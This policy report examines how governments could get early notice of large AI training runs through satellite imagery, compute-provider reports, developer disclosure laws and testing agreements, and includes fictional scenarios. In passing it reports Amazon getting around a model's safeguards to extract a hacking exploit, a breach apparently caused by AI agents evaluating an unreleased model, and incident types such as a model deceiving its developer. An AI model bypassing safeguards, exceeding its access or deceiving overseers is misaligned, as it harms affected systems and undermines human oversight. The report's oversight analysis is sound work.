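Once construction of a data centre starts, the company will probably finish it. SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of construction projects, says it has never seen a data centre project cancelled after land clearing. Schedules and tenants are less certain. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to use a 900-megawatt site next door, as Epoch AI reported. An observer who had assumed that all new capacity there was for OpenAI would have attributed the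 900-megawatt site to the wrong developer.

### What the signals leave out

The user is often unknown even at very large sites. A data centre in Ulanqab has the equivalent of about 123,000 H100s, more than Horinger, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. A change of user may not be visible from outside. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI built and still owns, but the site's cooling towers would look the same whichever company was running the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly concludes that the US government can't learn how customers use Chinese computing without something like a know-your-customer scheme.

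Training and inference both heat the chips, so turning fans could mean either. Rapid power readings can help a provider tell them apart, but monthly electricity totals average out the patterns that distinguish them.

Images are also too infrequent to catch the start of a run. Epoch AI has five high-resolution images of Abilene, the latest from 27 July 2026. A run on 100,000 of the chips used there can pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in two weeks, so it could start and pass it between two images. Even daily images would be unlikely to reveal the start if the same chips had been running experiments the day before.

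### Public signals and provider reports compared

| | Public signals | Provider reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Often a year or more before a site can train; little notice of a particular run | From the contract or the start of a run, depending on the rule |
| Detail | Location, usually the owner, rough capacity | Customer, chips, dates, estimated operations |
| Coverage | Large sites in any country; weaker for small ones | Sites of any size, but only where the law applies |
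| Cost | Images and analysts' time | Staff time at providers and the agency |
| False statements | Hard to hide a large building; easy to mislead about its use | Penalties discourage lies, but the agency needs other evidence to catch them |

Epoch AI warns that its database may be missing many data centres below 100 megawatts. About 15,000 Blackwell chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and at Abilene's ratio of power to chips they would need only about 45 megawatts. The largest training runs need far more power, so public signals are better at finding the sites that could set a new record than at finding every site that could cross a fixed threshold.

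Cost is a minor obstacle for a government. High-resolution satellite images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to FAS. At $3,000 each, quarterly images of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $1.2 million a year, plus analysts' salaries. An agency could start now, because buying images and reading permits requires no new reporting law.

Officials could use public signals to decide which compute providers to question. For example, satellite images might show a new 100-megawatt site with its fans running, but two quarters pass without a report from there. The site may be serving users or standing half empty, or the owner may have failed to file. Officials would know to call the owner and ask who has the chips, how many there are and when they went into service.

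Reports can also guide the search for satellite images. The fictional notice from Harrowgate Cloud listed 50,000 chips at one site. If they resembled Abilene's, they would need about 103 megawatts of IT power, and an estimate based on the site's cooling equipment would usually fall between 74 and 144 megawatts. If a clerk had entered 6,250 chips by mistake, the report would imply only 13 megawatts, and the images would expose the error. A false figure of 40,000 would imply 82 megawatts, which is within that range, so it would probably go unnoticed. Because cooling equipment shows only how many chips a building could hold, even a large mismatch would be a reason to ask for purchase records or electricity bills before accusing anyone.

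## How do provider reports compare with what developers disclose themselves?

Developers know far more about their models than compute providers do, but most current rules don't require them to share it until a model is close to release. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which can require a developer to give notice in the first weeks of training. American rules and agreements mostly deal with models that already exist and rely on the developer to come forward. Provider reports would therefore add most when officials have never heard of a developer, or when a known developer doesn't report.

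### What developers disclose under current rules

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. According to a recital in the Act, developers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold because they reserve their computing well in advance. The Commission's guidelines ask developers to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run starts.

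This notice can come as early as a provider report tied to the start of training. Suppose again that OpenAI began training GPT-6 Astra on 20 January 2026 with 100,000 chips. The training run would have passed 10²⁵ operations in about a day and a half, so OpenAI's notice would have been due by 4 February, 211 days before release. A provider with 15 days to report the start of training would have had the same deadline.

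The duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market, though. A model that an American developer keeps for its own staff would generally fall outside it, and a developer that hasn't decided whether to sell a model in Europe could argue that it owes no notice yet. The notice also goes to the European Commission, so American officials don't see it unless the Commission or the developer passes it on.

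California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure later in a model's life. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, so the report may not appear until release day. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. If employees use a model for six weeks before its release, the chance that a quarterly summary falls due in that time is slightly less than even. If they use it for three weeks, the chance is about one in four.

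New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York has already opened registration for large frontier developers, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Officials can use a register to identify which companies work at the frontier, but not to learn when one of them starts a new training run.

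The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), it has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release since 2024, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give it early access. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta was not among the companies named. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to give the office a basis in law.

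| Rule or agreement | When information is due | Does it reveal a run before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ OP, or of knowing that the model will | Yes, for models meant for the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Model report by deployment; internal-use summary about every three months; incidents within 15 days | Sometimes, once employees use the model |
| New York RAISE Act | Incidents within 72 hours; registration and a published framework | Only by chance, for example after an incident |
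| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Only by chance |
| CAISI agreements | Before public release | Reveals a model ready for testing, usually late in the process |

BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 would have given American officials up to six months' notice of planned runs, but it never took effect.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created another voluntary route. Section 3 tells officials to design a framework under which developers can ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The framework would also let them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models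 are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

The right to ask is the part that could produce early notice, since a developer could approach the government during training or even before it. Companies also want to know early whether their models are likely to be covered, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But the order sets no deadline for asking, and the NSA can't measure a model's hacking abilities until some version of it exists to test.

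In practice, the government seems to want models late in development. After a White House briefing in August, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials had reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model. That would reduce the risk from internal use, but only once the developer hands the model over.

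Counting the 30 days back from when the first trusted partner gets access is still better for officials than counting back from public release. If a developer gives a model to selected companies in April and to everyone in June, the government's access can begin in March instead of May.

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but chose not to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Sources told Nolan that open-weight models appear to be left out. The secrecy is a particular problem for early notice, because a small developer that has never seen the threshold may not realise that officials would want to hear from it.

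The order rules out using the relevant section to create a mandatory licence, and it invokes no statute that could support one, as Just Security observes. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Some evidence supports this. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave them early access to a cybersecurity model.

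This kind of pressure works on a company that officials know about and that wants to sell its model. A developer that plans to keep a model for its own use has much less reason to come forward.

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a further accord with Trump. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These commitments do not include announcing training runs.

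### Two bills that would make disclosure compulsory

Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S.5061, would give the NSA a right to see frontier models. The FRONTIER Act in the House would mainly require documents, which would go to the Commerce Department.

| | S.5061 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that could pose serious risks, judged by ability | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ OP |
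| Main advance duty | NSA access 21 days before release | Registration and internal-use summaries |
| What officials receive | Model weights and the software to run them | Company details, risk summaries and audit reports |
| Notice of each training run | No | No |

King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains how Warner's bill would work. The developer would have to hand over its model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. It would also have to enter the model in a public registry before introducing it. The NSA could give advice on security threats but couldn't delay the release, even if it hadn't finished testing. A developer that refused access could be fined at least $100,000 for every day the model was available without the resulting guidance.

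Because the bill's definition depends on what a model can do, the developer may not know whether its model is covered until training is nearly over. Astra would have been due at the NSA on 13 August 2026, six days after OpenAI concluded that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

The FRONTIER Act bases coverage on training compute, so a developer could know in advance that it will be covered. But the bill makes little use of this. Under the US House of Representatives' draft, a company becomes a frontier developer only once it has started training a model above the threshold, and a newly qualifying large developer has 90 days to register. In 90 days, 100,000 of the chips used for Astra could perform about 6.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Once registered, the developer would not have to update its entry when it starts another training run.

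Large developers would also have to send Commerce a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models at least every three months, unless Commerce agreed to a different schedule. The summary could reveal an unannounced model, but only after employees had begun using it. A summary due at the end of March 2026 would have covered Mythos Preview one week before Anthropic announced it.

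Incident reports might reveal some models sooner, but only after something had gone wrong. A developer would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model deceiving the company in a way that substantially raised the risk of catastrophe. The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use.

Developers would have to publish a report on each new model no later than deployment. A developer that released a model confidentially to selected customers for security reasons could postpone publication, but would have to give Commerce the report by the date of that limited release. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing would not count as deployment.

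Neither bill is known to have passed either chamber. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on 23 July 2026 to replace differing state rules with national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to debate and amend it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate that month, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

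King & Spalding thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form this session. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then would have to be reintroduced.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access from inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that he would match the commitment. Lau and colleagues note that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay but announced nothing similar.

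Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company gave six staff of the evaluation group METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but can't veto them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

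These evaluators could learn about a model earlier than almost anyone else outside the company. Someone who works alongside the research staff may hear about a large run while the staff are still planning it, and can ask what it is for, which a compute provider cannot do. But the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, because an examiner works for the regulator, while METR is a private organisation. Neither company has publicly committed to letting its evaluators tell a government when training starts. If the evaluators first mention a model in a published report, officials may learn of it no earlier than everyone else.

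The FRONTIER Act would create a similar arrangement that includes reporting to the government. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its work would cover internal use. It would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. That is too infrequent for timely notice of a training run, but the licence could require the organisation to send a short message whenever a large run began.

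### What each side can add

| | Provider reports | Developer disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | From the contract or the first weeks of training, depending on the rule | First weeks of training under the EU Act; usually the last month or so under US testing arrangements |
| Detail | Customer, chips, site, dates and estimated operations | Purpose, design, abilities, safeguards and release plans |
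| Coverage | Any large customer of a provider within the law, including an unknown one | Developers that know of a duty and comply, or that volunteer; can include training on foreign or in-house hardware |
| Independence | A second company's records if the hardware is rented; none if it is in-house | The developer's own account, unless an auditor or evaluator checks it |
| Cost | Low for each report, plus the cost of checking customers | Low for a notice of training; much higher for testing, audits and secure access to models |

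A compute provider has its own reasons to report accurately. If a developer tried to delay scrutiny by describing a large training run as a set of experiments, its provider would gain little from supporting that description and could be fined for a false report.

A compute provider has an incentive to protect the developer it reports on, because it wants to keep a valuable customer and may own part of it. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic and still warned officials about Fable 5, which shows that a provider will sometimes report against its customer's immediate interest. But one voluntary call is not much evidence of how providers would behave under a permanent duty to report.

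Reporting duties on developers can also cover training runs that duties on providers miss. If an American company trains a model on a Malaysian firm's chips, the United States can require the company to give notice even when it has no authority over the Malaysian firm. A duty on the developer also avoids the need to decide who counts as the compute provider at a leased site.

### Would a duty on developers be enough?

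One argument against provider reports is that there are few frontier developers, and officials already know the leading ones, talk to them often and test many of their models. Congress could require each of these companies to notify the government when it plans a training run above a threshold, much as the EU does. The developer would state the run's purpose as well as its size, so no provider would have to guess what its customer was doing, and Google wouldn't have to report on a rival. For these companies, a duty on developers would give officials most of what they need at very low cost.

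That is a good reason to adopt a disclosure duty for developers, and the lack of one is a bigger gap in American law than the lack of provider reports. But the duty works only if developers comply, and officials would need another source to discover that a developer hadn't.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how little outsiders may know about a model before something goes wrong. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May 2026, when agents were evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI confirmed the breach in July. What officials knew about the model in between isn't public. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director of US law and policy at the legal research institute LawAI, says voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient". She wants mandatory incident reports and more visibility into internal use. Officials could have learned from a provider report months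 earlier that a large run was under way, which would have given them a reason to ask about it, though the report wouldn't have prevented the breach or revealed what the agents were doing.

A second source prevents the most missed runs when its errors are unrelated to the first's. Suppose developers conduct 70 runs a year above a threshold and fail to report one in ten, so officials miss seven. If separate providers also failed to report one in ten, at random, officials would miss only 0.7 runs a year on average. But if half the runs took place on developers' own hardware, and the same staff filed both reports for those runs and left out the same ones, officials would miss about four. The error rates are invented, but the calculation shows why provider reports are more useful for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Google or Meta.

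Developer rules are more likely to miss a little-known developer, because their spending and revenue thresholds can exempt it. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 83 million H100-hours, which would cost $166 million at $2 an hour. A newcomer could pay for six such runs before its spending reached the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion minimum for large developers. Even then, it wouldn't have to register without $50 million in revenue. It would still have to publish a report when it deployed a model and file an incident report after a serious incident. If it kept the model to itself and had no such incident, these provisions wouldn't require it to report anything to the government.

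Journalists and investors would probably notice a company that raised this much money, so officials might well have heard of it. They would be less likely to know that it had started training in March on 38,000 chips. Its provider would know, and a rule based on the size of the job would require the provider to report it, whatever the customer's revenue. The rule would also cover a foreign developer that rents American chips through a front company, although the provider would have to find out who was behind the order.

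Neither provider reports nor developer disclosures would reveal a developer that trained on its own hardware and ignored its disclosure duties, or one beyond the reach of the law. In other cases, a government could require a short notice from both the compute provider and the developer. If the provider reported a large run and the developer had filed nothing, officials would know which developer to contact.

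## What would an agency do with early notice of a training run?

An agency would answer most notices with a few checks, a phone call and a date to review the case. In a few cases, it would book safety tests, advise the developer on protecting the model from theft, or warn the people who defend important computer systems. American officials could already do most of this if the developer cooperated. A reporting duty would not let them delay or stop training, which requires a separate legal power. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two models, but only after their developer had released them.

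### From the report to a decision

No US body has the job of receiving provider reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be the obvious choice because it drafted both reporting rules in 2024. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has the staff to ask technical questions. (The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Between them, they could handle a report in six steps:

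1. Check the figures. Software at BIS tests whether the chips, hours and operations agree, and whether another provider has already reported the same job.
2. Identify the customer. An analyst looks up its number and owners. If the company is unfamiliar, BIS compares the owners with its own export blacklist and the Treasury's sanctions lists.
3. Compare the run with what officials already know, such as the developer's earlier runs, its own disclosures and satellite images of the site.
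4. Ask the developer what the provider can't know: what the model is for, when reinforcement learning starts, when employees will begin using the model, and who could copy the weights.
5. Decide who else needs the information. For an ordinary run, a few officials may be enough.
6. Choose a response and set a date for the next review.

An agency often doesn't need to act on early notice. If a well-known developer starts a run about as large as its last one and already has a testing agreement with CAISI, officials only need to note when the run is expected to end.

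A run's size is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, so officials should start with the least burdensome responses and take more burdensome ones only when the answers they receive or early tests justify them.

### Responses and the powers they need

| Response | US bodies that could do it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | CAISI; the National Security Agency (NSA) for hacking ability | The developer must agree |
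| Advise on protection against theft | The cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI | The developer can ignore the advice |
| Prepare cyber defences | CISA; a Treasury-led clearinghouse | CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies; companies take part voluntarily |
| Investigate an unknown or foreign developer | The FBI at home; the NSA and CIA abroad | Existing powers, with strict limits on spying on Americans |
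| Plan for wider effects, such as on jobs or health | The departments responsible | No new power needed |
| Delay or stop training | None with a general power | Would need a new law in most cases |

With several months' notice, CAISI could reserve staff and write new tests before the model exists. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give designated officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It also promised to provide computing power for government testers' research and technical staff to work beside them. These promises come from one company, which could withdraw them.

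Advice on preventing theft of the weights is most useful early in training, because a developer saves copies of them throughout the run. In Executive Order 14409, the White House told the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse that confirms software flaws and coordinates repairs.

The EU gives one body much of the authority that Washington divides among several. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles the notices developers must send under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, too late for the European institutions that had asked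 for access to Claude Mythos Preview that spring. They also apply to models on the market, so they don't give the Commission a general power to halt training.

### How the US government restricted two models in June 2026

The government's action against Anthropic shows how far American officials can go without a law written for AI.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
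| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that it has got around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to either model |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to customers worldwide |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Legally, then, Commerce had imposed an export control and removed it 18 days later, without ever banning Americans from using the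 models.

The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one exploit that Amazon had obtained from Fable 5, and reported that all of them could produce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, the government took a product away from every customer because of an ability they could get from other models.

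Anthropic still trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The government has not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Commerce most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public comment. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

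Using one against a model that runs on the company's own servers is legally doubtful, because the weights stay on those servers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter was aimed at the models themselves, not at particular outputs, and that BIS has said potential access alone does not count as a release of technology. The House of Representatives also seems to have thought the existing law too narrow, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

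None of this gave Commerce a general power to stop training. A control on a model's weights could slow training by shutting out foreign researchers, though a developer with enough American staff could carry on. Rozenshtein also warns that the excluded researchers might be the people a developer needs to fix the problem.

DW reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI objected that this approach was unsustainable, Gold wrote in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report on the government's AI oversight. OpenAI later released the model widely.

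More notice might not have prevented the June order. Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and had worked with them on the safeguards for weeks. But the officials had no agreed way to judge a bypass and decide how serious a response it deserved. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on four points: how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find.

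Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework. An earlier draft reportedly asked for access to models up to 90 days before release, but the final order allows up to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The law firm also notes that the order doesn't mention any consequences for a developer that doesn't take part.

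Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished its unpublished testing framework on time but did not disclose what the tests measure or when companies would start using them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much testing has followed.

### What defenders did with early access to Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic says this programme, Project Glasswing, included launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.

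Anthropic and about 50 partners found flaws very quickly. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of an earlier version, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

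Repairs took longer. Anthropic wrote in May that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift its support towards that work. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Mozilla's patches show that an organisation can patch flaws quickly when it controls its own code, but many flaws are in software that volunteers maintain and thousands of companies use, where one organisation can't fix everything.

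A report at the start of training could have given officials time to prepare for repairing these flaws, though it would not have helped anyone find them, because there was not yet a model to search with. If Anthropic began training three months before employees got the model on 24 February, a prompt provider report would have arrived in late November or early December 2025, about four months before the public announcement. President Trump did not order the clearinghouse until eight weeks after the announcement. In the extra months, officials could have recruited people to verify flaws and agreed on how to distribute patches. But they would have needed Anthropic to tell them to prepare for a model that was good at hacking.

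### A notice about a known developer

Suppose officials receive Harrowgate Cloud's fictional notice about Lindel Labs, which is training on 50,000 chips. Lindel is a registered developer with a CAISI testing agreement. Its largest earlier training run used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Date (2027) | What officials learn | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The new run will probably reach 3.3 × 10²⁶ OP, three times Lindel's previous record | Call Lindel |
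| 16 March | The model will write software; employees will use it from 2 August and customers from 1 October | Reserve testers for July and offer advice on protecting the weights |
| 15 April | Harrowgate's update shows the run continuing at a slightly higher speed | No change |
| 8 July | Lindel has an early version ready | Begin tests |
| 22 July | The model can find and exploit serious software flaws without help | Tell CISA and the clearinghouse, and agree with Lindel on which defenders get access first |

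Defenders would have ten weeks before the public release. Officials would have 11 days to discuss safeguards with Lindel before its employees started using the model. If officials and Lindel had first spoken when the model was ready for release, both periods would already have passed.

If the July tests found nothing unusual, the false alarm would have taken up perhaps 60 days of staff time, mostly on testing, and Lindel would still release its model on schedule. Warning every power company and hospital in March because the run was large would have been a bigger mistake. They might have spent money preparing for an ability the model didn't have, and taken the next warning less seriously.

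### A notice about an unknown customer

On 14 May 2027, Harrowgate reports a second customer, Corvane Research. Corvane has no customer number and registered in Delaware four months ago. A foreign holding company owns it. On 3 May, Corvane started a job on 40,000 H100 chips. Harrowgate thinks, with low confidence, that the job is initial training. At 34% of peak speed, the job would reach 10²⁶ operations on 28 July, so officials have 75 days' notice.

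On 17 May, BIS finds no match for the owners on its blacklist or the sanctions lists, and nobody at CAISI has heard of the company. The next day, officials ask Harrowgate for the ownership documents it collected and ask Corvane what the job is, with a deadline of 28 May. By then, Corvane could have performed about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold, so waiting carries little risk.

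Corvane may have an innocent explanation. In that case, it replies on 26 May that it is simulating molecules for a drug company and sends a contract to prove it. Harrowgate's power readings fit that account. Officials close the file after about ten days of staff work, and Corvane's lawyers have spent some time responding.

Switching off the cluster during the enquiry would have cost far more. At $2 per chip-hour, 40,000 chips cost $1.92 million a day, so a stop from 14 to 26 May would have wasted about $23 million of computing. If one unknown customer in 20 were a front for someone dangerous, stopping all 20 for 12 days would cost the 19 innocent ones about $440 million. Enquiries like this one into all 20 would take about 200 days of staff work.

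Suppose instead that Corvane doesn't answer, and the documents point to a foreign defence company as its owner. BIS would then brief the FBI, which can investigate inside the United States, and intelligence agencies could look into the owner abroad. If the owner were under full US sanctions, existing law would require Harrowgate to stop serving Corvane.

If it was not, officials would have no sure way to stop the suspicious run, even though they had learned of it two months before it crossed the threshold. Commerce could try a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but Corvane uses the chips remotely, the situation the Remote Access Security Act would cover. Harrowgate could voluntarily end the contract if the terms allowed it.

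### Would anyone read the reports?

American banks file so many reports that officials never look at most of them. They filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). They also filed 20.5 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000.

Over ten years, law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in the main database, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Part of the problem is that regulators set the reporting threshold in 1972 and never raised it. If it had kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and at least 90% of the reports would have been unnecessary. A fixed compute threshold could cause the same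 problem much faster, because training runs grow faster than prices.

Suspicious activity reports should be more useful, since a bank files one only when something looks wrong. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 2017 data, banks that kept track reported that a median of only 4% of these reports led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. The institute represents large banks, which would like fewer duties. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank, so 4% understates how often the reports help.

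The IRS (2026) reported that its criminal investigators searched bank reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, but that only 11.7% of investigations began with one. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, takes this as evidence against the whole reporting system. He estimates that the year's 28.7 million reports started about 275 IRS investigations. Applying the IRS percentage to his own estimate of 2,631 investigations gives about 308, and other agencies open cases too, but neither correction undermines his broader argument. If officials mostly consult reports after they already suspect someone, he argues, they could get a warrant for the records instead.

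This is a serious objection to provider reports as well, because they are meant to inform officials before they suspect anything. If officials left the notices unread until an incident, requiring providers to keep records would be almost as good.

The difference in scale makes that less likely. Epoch AI's median forecast puts nearly 70 models a year above 10²⁶ operations. If providers sent four notices about each, the agency would receive about 280 a year, or roughly one per working day. Suppose each notice takes half a day to check, ten large runs a year each need 20 days of further work, and five unknown customers each need ten days. The total is 390 working days a year, less than two full-time jobs. These times are guesses, but six people could do the work even if it took three times as long.

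Testing would strain the staff much more. CAISI completed its first 40 or so evaluations in about two years, or roughly 20 a year. At that rate it could test the 11 models a year that Epoch AI expects near the frontier in 2030, but not all 70. It also tests foreign models, and sometimes tests the same model more than once.

CAISI has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year in funding, according to Gold. Its British counterpart has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A bill before the House would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. That would comfortably pay for staff to read the notices, but probably not for much more testing.

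An agency could also find out whether the reports it receives are useful. GAO recommended that the Treasury set goals for the usefulness of cash reports and measure the results. Officials handling compute providers' reports could count how many led to a question they would not otherwise have asked. If almost none had done so after two or three years, the case for keeping the reporting requirement would be weak.

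### Who would be in charge?

A provider would be reporting to a government that has not settled who oversees AI. Amazon raised its concerns about Fable 5 with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the June order had no interagency review and required none, S&P Global (2026) reported.

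Executive Order 14409 gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and asks them to consult Commerce. Many people in the industry think CAISI should be their main contact because of its expertise. But after CAISI announced testing agreements with three companies in May, the White House had it delete the announcement and told it to stay out of interagency meetings, Gold's sources said. Some officials prefer the NSA for testing, while others think its secrecy rules would complicate the work.

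The arrangement kept changing in the autumn. The White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. By November CAISI had no permanent head and its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention, but critics worry that he could suppress findings that embarrassed the industry.

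Under these conditions, a notice could easily reach three offices that each expected another to call the developer. The reporting rule could prevent this by naming one office to receive notices and giving it deadlines, such as two working days to check a report and ten to contact the customer. The office would also need legal authority to require answers, because CAISI's agreements are voluntary and no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds.

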